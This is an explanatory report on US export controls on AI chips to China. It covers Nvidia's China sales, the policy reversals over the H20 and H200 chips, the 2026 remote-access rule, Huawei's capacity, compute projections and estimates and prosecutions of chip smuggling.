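Nvidia's annual reports give its revenue from China and Hong Kong for all products, including gaming chips:

| Financial year ending in January | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

The first controls came three-quarters of the way through Nvidia's 2023 financial year. Over the next two years its sales in China nearly tripled, because demand for AI chips was growing everywhere and Nvidia kept designing chips that the rules allowed. China's share of Nvidia's total sales fell because sales elsewhere grew even faster. In 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, and Nvidia's revenue from China dropped from $5.5 billion in the quarter that ended in April to $2.8 billion in the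 next.

In May 2025, Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 50%, and in October he said it had fallen to zero. He was using these figures to argue for looser rules, but the share has surely fallen. Beijing contributed to the fall by discouraging companies from buying the H20. The zero figure counts only legal sales inside China, so it leaves out smuggled chips and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

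### Which predictions came true

Huang was right that Nvidia would lose its Chinese customers and that Huawei would benefit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. By then, Huawei was selling every AI chip it could make.

Huang's warnings about the rest of the world have held up less well. In May 2026 he said Huawei was competing with American companies abroad. Four months later, Huawei postponed its sales abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The delay also undercuts critics of the diffusion rule who predicted that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones, since Huawei had few to sell them, at least in 2026.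 Huang also said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race. He set no date, and China has not won so far.

Anthropic was more accurate about Huawei's output. The 4% share it cited for 2026 nearly matches Epoch's September estimate. Amodei's view that China would need 10 to 15 years to catch up on chips also fits the evidence so far, though nobody can confirm it yet.

Anthropic warned in 2025 that restricted countries could face training costs ten times higher by 2027. That estimate looks too high. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip does about 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar, and the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. Worse software and higher power use add to Chinese labs' costs, but probably not enough to make them ten times higher. The bigger problem is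 that these labs can't buy enough chips at any normal price.

### What would have happened without the controls

None of these results proves that the controls worked or failed, because nobody knows what China would have done without them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that Chinese companies were developing their own chips years before the AI boom. Huawei had an especially strong motive because Washington restricted its access to American technology in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020, well before limiting Nvidia's sales to China. Huawei would almost certainly have kept working on its Ascend chips even if Chinese companies could have bought any Nvidia chip.

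Weak enforcement also makes the effect harder to measure. When analysts took apart a Huawei 910C, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's success in 2025 came partly from foreign parts that the controls should have blocked, so it is poor evidence that the controls led China to learn how to make advanced chips.

The limits on Nvidia's sales in China give Huawei more customers and more money, but the limits on China's purchases of advanced lithography machines and HBM keep Huawei from making enough chips for those customers. Because Huawei is currently short of chips, Nvidia's absence raises its prices and profits more than its output. In the longer run, the extra money could pay for new factories, which is the part of Huang's argument that remains plausible.

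Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects the effects of two future policies. The first would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through American cloud companies. The second would stop smuggling and unlicensed remote access, and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. The table shows the computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of the total available to Chinese companies.

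| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American clouds | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would widen the 2027 gap in computing power from 6 times to 12 times. That implies that Chinese companies would otherwise get about half of their 2027 computing power through channels that Washington could close.

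The projections can also be used to roughly test Huang's argument. If strict controls made China's chip industry grow fast, while access to American chips would have kept its growth slow, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy. If China's industry grows at the same rate in both cases, which Beijing's subsidies make quite likely, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. Huang could still be right about the 2030s, when a stronger Chinese industry would have had longer to grow. These are one firm's projections, but they suggest that the controls would have to speed up Chinese chipmaking a great deal to backfire by 2030.

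### If algorithms matter more than chips

In December 2026, Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the recent progress in AI while proposing ways for labs to slow down together. He wasn't discussing export controls, but he said most of that year's Claude models used under 10^26 training operations, a figure that bears directly on what controls can prevent.

Horinger could probably handle a training run of that size. If each H100-equivalent ran at 30% of the H100's top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the site would manage

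81,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second

At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 48 days, or about three and a half months using the lowest estimate of the site's capacity. Huawei's software might make the real run slower, but not impossible. The controls therefore do not stop China from training a model on the scale of most Claude models released in 2026, and a Chinese lab that knew Anthropic's methods could probably build a similar one.

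This is less computing power than many people expected frontier models to need. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that a 2023 version of ChatGPT took about 25,000 GPUs to train and that experts thought the number could reach millions by 2030. Running at 30% of top speed, about 43,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure was bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply noted that Kaplan's "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

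The case for controls now depends more on the chips that labs need for research and running their models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), said progress may speed up further as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs grow only slightly. Parrack argues that a country with more chips can also run more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

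Some algorithms are also hard to discover without large experiments. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that tested it only on small models might discard it. Horinger could run an experiment of 10^25 operations in about five days, so a leading Chinese lab can do some work at this scale, but far less than an American rival.

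Tadepalli also credits research chips with much of the recent progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, had attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half when the estimate accounts for the extra chips Anthropic would have bought to test its researchers' ideas. In the simple model he uses, halving a lab's research computing power slows its software progress by about 27%. If strict enforcement halved China's computing power, as Rhodium projects, and the cut fell evenly on research, Chinese labs' progress would slow noticeably.

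But the same model implies that Chinese labs should already be much further behind. With equal staff but a seventh of its rival's computing power, a lab would progress about 42% as fast and fall about 14 months further behind over two years. The actual gap has stayed under a year. The most likely reason is that Chinese labs can copy some of what others discover, and a shortage of chips slows a lab much less while it can copy. They read published research and, according to Anthropic, train on the answers of American models.

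Kaplan's post therefore weakens the claim that controls can keep a particular model out of China's reach, but leaves largely intact the claim that they slow Chinese research. The next year should test that second claim better than the last four did. Parekh describes how Washington and the American labs moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time in November 2026. But if Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the chip controls and how much to the end of distillation.

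## Why did the rules on chip sales to China keep changing?

The rules kept changing mainly because President Trump treated them as something to bargain with. Between April 2025 and November 2026, his administration restricted Nvidia's H20, allowed it again, asked for a share of the revenue, approved the much stronger H200, and then limited how much computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump shortly before each relaxation, but officials said the first relaxation was part of a trade deal with China. Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips, so Nvidia sold far fewer than it had hoped.

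### The restriction on the H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The chip's total processing performance was below the published limits, so officials used a different test. According to an Nvidia filing (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its speed at exchanging data with other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials said they worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence.

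The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can quickly impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. It can also undo most of the effect by granting licences, which makes the requirement easy to trade away.

Nvidia had built up a stock of H20 chips that it could not easily sell elsewhere. It warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, according to TheFly's *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products* (2025). It eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, according to its May quarterly results (Nvidia, 2025). H20 sales had brought in $4.6 billion that quarter before the restriction, about a tenth of the company's revenue.

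Lobbying had not prevented the restriction on the H20. Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club on 4 April. On 9 April, NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip after Huang promised to invest in American data centres. The government notified Nvidia of the restriction the same day.

The official security reason is credible, because the H20's fast memory and connections make it useful in large clusters, and Anthropic had asked for the restriction a month earlier. But the tariff war was also escalating that week. On 4 April China had begun to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. Officials did not publicly describe the H20 restriction as retaliation, so the only evidence for that explanation is the timing.

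### The reversal in July

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes this as a quiet reversal of a three-month-old policy.

The documented meeting makes lobbying an obvious explanation, but administration officials pointed to trade negotiations with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," referring to an agreement to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks in Geneva and London. In June, however, Bessent had told Congress that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. Either the policy had changed since then or one of his statements was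 misleading. If the change was a favour to Nvidia, officials also had a reason to present it as a concession made to Beijing in exchange for something.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the decision on other grounds. He called the H20 an outdated chip and argued that selling it would stop Huawei from using a protected home market to finance its expansion abroad. Huang made essentially the same argument. The *New York Times* reported that before seeing the president, Huang had found allies in the White House, including Sacks. But Sacks had opposed broad export controls for some time, so he may have needed little persuading from Nvidia.

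The lobbying and the trade talks probably reinforced each other. China's limits on rare earths were hurting American manufacturers, which gave Trump a reason to offer China something. If he believed Huang and Sacks that the H20 was harmless, allowing its sale would have seemed a small concession. This is an inference, because nobody has published a record of what Huang said to him.

Twenty former officials and security experts, including Matt Pottinger, answered in a letter to Lutnick that the H20 was not outdated for running AI models. They were right about that, because its fast memory makes it good at generating text.

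### The 15% arrangement

The *Financial Times* reported that BIS did not begin issuing licences until 8 August, two days after Huang had met Trump again, and that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Trump confirmed the arrangement on 11 August. He said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down.

Trump almost certainly wanted the money, because he described the bargain himself. But he had decided to allow the sales about a month earlier, so the payment explains the timing of the licences better than it explains the reversal. If H20 sales had returned to $4.6 billion a quarter, the 15% payment would have been $690 million a quarter.

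Critics argued that the 15% payment made no sense as security policy, because a fee would not reduce any danger the H20 posed in Chinese hands, and Nvidia should not have needed a licence if the chip was harmless. They also thought it was illegal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act does not let the government charge a fee for considering a licence application. The administration never published a regulation to put the payment into effect, and Nvidia warned investors that paying could expose it to lawsuits.

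Chinese officials then made the dispute largely irrelevant by discouraging purchases of the H20. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden means of tracking or disabling it. Nvidia denied that it did. In August the authorities urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology had insulted senior leaders in Beijing. The insult may have contributed to the policy, but China also wanted its companies to buy from Huawei.

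Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. At 15%, the government's share would have been $7.5 million.

### The much larger concession on the H200

Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Huang wanted permission to sell a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior advisers had persuaded Trump not to raise it with Xi. Huang met Trump again on 3 December and told reporters that day that he did not know whether China would accept the H200, a chip older than Blackwell but far more powerful than the H20.

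Five days later Trump announced on social media that he would allow sales of the H200 to "approved customers", and that the government would take 25%. JD Supra (2026) notes that the offer also covered AMD's MI325X. Blackwell chips remained off limits.

The table compares the chips and lists the limits that BIS set for the new policy in January. Memory bandwidth is in terabytes (trillions of bytes) per second.

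| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Position from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Case-by-case review |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6.0 | Case-by-case review |
| Limit of the new policy | below 21,000 | below 6.5 | |
| Blackwell B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic but reads its memory only 1.2 times as fast. The concession therefore mattered most for training. A training run that needs 43,000 H200s would need about 290,000 H20s to finish in the same time. Generating text depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new piece of text. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and an H200 at most 69 times.

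The limits also fit the two companies' products closely. The MI325X is only 82 points below the TPP limit. BIS seems to have written its 2026 rule to fit chips that the president had already promised to allow, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit a rule.

The trade explanation is weaker for December than for July. Trump said he had told Xi of the decision and that Xi "responded positively", but no official named anything that China gave in return. A wish to preserve the October truce may have contributed. There is more evidence that the decision reflected a belief that Huawei was catching up. Sacks had been making that case in public, and White House officials had reportedly concluded that Huawei's best system matched one of Nvidia's. Huang's meeting five days before the announcement suggests that he influenced the decision, and the choice of the H200 looks like a compromise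 between his request for Blackwell and some advisers' opposition to it.

Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. He also complained that President Biden had forced companies to build degraded products that nobody wanted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the official reasoning in a January press release. He said that controls should change as technology does, and that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

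Opponents replied that the H200 was better than anything Huawei could make in quantity, so the sales would give Chinese labs what they most lacked. The timing of Trump's announcement also embarrassed the administration, because the government was prosecuting people for sending China a chip it was about to license. That day, prosecutors unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026).

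### How the government arranged to collect 25%

The policy took effect on 15 January 2026, when BIS began case-by-case review of license applications for the H200 and similar chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that the change applied only to exports from the United States. Applications to send the same chips to China from another country still faced a presumption of denial.

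TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS required Nvidia to bring the chips to the United States for independent testing before shipping them to China. At the same time, the administration put a 25% tariff on imports of chips defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The tariff on a chip worth $27,000 would be $6,750.

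The US government cannot tax exports but can tax imports, so routing the chips through the United States for testing let it collect the money in a more defensible way than the 15% arrangement had. Testing can confirm that a chip is within the limits, but a trusted laboratory in Taiwan could probably have done it. The licence policy and the tariff also have matching thresholds, which strongly suggests that officials designed them together. Revenue therefore shaped the rule, even if it was not the main reason for allowing the sales.

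The conditions published in the Federal Register capped China sales at half of American sales. The exporter also had to certify that making chips for China would not take factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) warned exporters that just collecting the information for an application would be costly.

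These conditions addressed some objections on paper, but BIS would find several of them hard to check. Counting the chips that leave a US laboratory is much easier for an American official than finding out who is logging in to a data centre in China. Nvidia and its Chinese customers had also suggested edits to a draft of the terms.

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026) estimated that the cap still allowed China to buy about 900,000 chips, which it called twice the country's output of AI chips for the year. By Epoch AI's later figures, the gap is smaller, but those chips would still provide slightly more computing power than all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

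### Many licences and few deliveries

Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressured his staff to approve the sales faster. Their account is better evidence of political support for the sales than a calendar entry for a meeting, but it does not show who was pressuring Kessler.

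Haste may have weakened the screening of buyers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers. The company had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a Chinese investment firm on an American trade blacklist.

Yet hardly any chips arrived in the first half of the year. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Li found that more companies were getting American licences while deliveries stayed negligible (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

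Beijing was the main obstacle. Sacks had already said in December that China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, a remark that Roy (2026) recalled in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* when the January rule came out. The admission was damaging because Sacks wanted to sell the chips to take customers from Huawei, and China could protect Huawei by keeping Nvidia's chips out.

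In August China let in some H200 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing appears to have wanted its leading developers to have enough American chips to remain competitive, but not so many that they stopped buying Chinese ones.

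The rest of the chips were held in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China. Chips stored there still need Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

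The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At about $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters had reported the previous December, that is roughly 89,000 chips. A stock of 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of those chips as sales, or the sources may have been wrong about the number.

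On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Huang resigned five days earlier, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Reuters noted that she did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. The licences allowed the sales, so the decision to stop was Nvidia's own.

Beijing was refusing to let in a large stock of chips, which was reason enough for Nvidia to stop sending more. Politics may also have mattered. Huang had left amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". His statement fits either explanation, because both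 governments were citing national security.

### The November rule on data centres abroad

While the administration was loosening the limits on sales to China, it also left Chinese companies free to rent American chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains the legal reason: BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The November 2026 rule mostly keeps that interpretation and controls the chips themselves, through the licence requirement for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

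An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work between connected sites. If two data centres share resources as one system and each provides 8 million TPP (about 500 H100s) to Chinese customers, they count as 16 million TPP and need a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese companies after buying the chips. The firm thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals could be challenged.

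*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. BIS released it within days of his resignation, so the scandal very likely affected the timing. The idea predated the scandal, since BIS had asked cloud companies about remote access in 2023 and the House had already passed a bill to control it. The prospect of hostile hearings in Congress gave the administration another reason to act quickly.

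The rule also followed an open quarrel within the cabinet. Bessent had said that Lutnick's department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump, in response, suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China and added, "I understand both sides of it." Trump was acknowledging that trade relations may have delayed the enforcement of a security rule, which is much stronger evidence than the coincidence of dates that most accounts of these decisions rely on. The quarrel may also explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council took charge of the rule.

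The administration announced the new limits on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. He could have waited a week if his only aim had been to keep China happy. He may have wanted something new to bargain with, as he had with the H20, but no official has said so.

BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster has advised the industry to consider objecting to the 12 million threshold and to the method of adding linked data centres together.

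## How much smuggling is there, and why do companies dispute it?

On 30 April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" the next day. The two stories were poor evidence about AI chips, but the evidence for large-scale smuggling never depended on them. The best estimates suggest that several hundred thousand advanced chips had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. In December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

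### Baby bumps and lobsters

Both stories come from customs seizures. Combs, in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, traced them through the footnotes of Anthropic's submission. In 2022 the website Wccftech reported that Chinese customs officers had found 202 Intel processors and nine mobile phones inside a woman's fake belly. In 2023 PC Mag reported that Hong Kong authorities had intercepted 70 graphics cards in a box of live lobsters. Combs points out that none of these goods was nearly as powerful as the chips AI companies want.

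Anthropic described the goods correctly, since the woman carried processors and graphics cards contain GPUs. But it presented both cases as attempts to evade export controls, which is doubtful. Customs officers in China and Hong Kong enforce their own import rules, not American ones, so these smugglers were more likely avoiding taxes.

Nvidia's spokesperson objected that nobody smuggles "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). That is true of Nvidia's largest Blackwell system, which Combs compares to a car. Single cards are much easier to carry, and one alleged smuggler was a college student with six A100s. At six chips a trip, though, moving 10,000 would take almost 1,700 trips.

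Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic answered that national security mattered more than any company's interests, and correctly called shell companies and smuggling a "well-documented issue". Its post had also mentioned cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which Nvidia did not address in its joke about lobsters.

Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, described some of this evidence in written testimony to the House science committee. In mid-2024, journalists at The Information interviewed people from eight separate smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection. Anthropic would have made a stronger case by describing these networks.

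### How many chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The paper models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips from server builders or chipmakers, and send some of them on to China. The researchers ran the model many times with different guesses about how many front companies there were and how much each bought.

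CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

A later study, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), starts from the fact that every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the number at both ends. For the first, it added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. It then made three adjustments, which a simplified calculation can roughly reproduce:

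- **Chips that may not have reached China.** Counting three-quarters of the chips in the largest case, which involves the server builder Super Micro, and half of those in the Megaspeed case leaves about 191,000.
- **False or exaggerated reports.** If the reports are 80% accurate, about 153,000 remain.
- **Smuggling that nobody has detected.** If journalists and investigators have found a quarter of the total, the real number is about 610,000.

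Epoch AI's full simulation gave a middle estimate of 530,000. The result depends heavily on how much of the smuggling investigators are assumed to have found. The simplified total would be about 190,000 if they had found 80% of it, and 1.5 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI based its figure of 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is little more than an educated guess. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged chips, and no court has yet established how many of those chips reached China.

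To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000 chips. It then combined this figure with its other estimate.

| Study | Period | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
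| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's total computing power. The three studies agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS.

Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have much less reason to mislead Chinese officials than Malaysian ones, because selling these chips is legal in China. At the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal roughly 100,000 chips. Two countries' figures can also differ for innocent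 reasons, such as goods traveling through a third port, so the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in about three months of 2025, after the United States restricted the H20. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s, which Nvidia could not legally sell there. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of the trade. The dollar figure is what Chinese buyers paid, and black-market prices can be up to twice the manufacturer's. Some of the same chips may appear in the Super Micro case, so adding the two totals could count those chips twice.

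### The main prosecutions

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to Fortune (2026), Liaw helped found Super Micro in 1993, Chang was its general manager in Taiwan, and Sun was an outside fixer.

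Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved about $2.5 billion of server purchases in 2024 and 2025. According to Converge Digest, they say about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, while Nvidia and Anthropic were arguing over Anthropic's claim that chips had been smuggled with live lobsters. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, put Liaw and Chang on leave.

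Avellar and Grunewald write that the men allegedly deceived inspectors by filling a site with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, complete with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant is accused of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

In the smaller Earthmade case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. The servers allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about who would use them. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman,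 Ladd and colleagues, 2026), the servers contained RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming GPUs as well as A100s and H100s.

In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia GPUs to China through the same two countries. The alleged shipments ran from October 2022, when the first controls appeared, until July 2025. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators pieced together such cases from shipping and payment records months or years later.

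Most of these accounts are still allegations. In one smaller case involving a company called Hao Global, a plea agreement supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China. Smuggling is clearly profitable, though. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

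### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that was the main subject of the Senate's questions to Huang, runs data centres and rents out computing power. It has imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have ties to China.

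Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips partly because it imported more than Nvidia had catalogued at its sites. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The other 50,000 might have been in storage or at sites Nvidia hadn't checked, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

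The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Megaspeed could have bought them from server builders or resellers, in which case Nvidia's decision to cut off a suspicious customer had little practical effect.

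On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the Super Micro case and alleged that the scheme had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors say Shao financed purchases for Megaspeed, helped arrange shipments to China and used his own companies to hide the real buyers (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Some chips allegedly went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not a defendant. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

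In April, Epoch AI treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate in its smuggling estimates. If the new charges mean the two cases overlap, it may have counted some chips twice.

### Nvidia's changing position

In 2025 Nvidia said that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. That was hard to defend even then, because Singapore had already arrested three men on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, and several news organisations had interviewed smugglers. Nvidia may have meant that nobody had proved a particular diversion to its satisfaction, which is a much narrower claim.

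Huang dropped this position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He had resigned as chief executive in November but held the post again when he testified. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

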